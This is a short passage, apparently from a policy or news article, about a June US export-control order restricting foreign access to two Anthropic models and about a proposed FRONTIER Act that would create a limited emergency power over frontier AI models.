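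On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government came close to meeting the condition when it used export controls to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because the models were already on the market. Anthropic's current pause in releasing new frontier models does not count either, because it is voluntary. No government appears to have met the condition by early December.

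The June order shows that the government can already restrict a frontier model at short notice, under a law written for other purposes. The FRONTIER Act would give it a power specifically for this, with time limits, written reasons and a right to a hearing. The act would also make that the only power federal officials could use against an imminent catastrophic risk from a frontier model.
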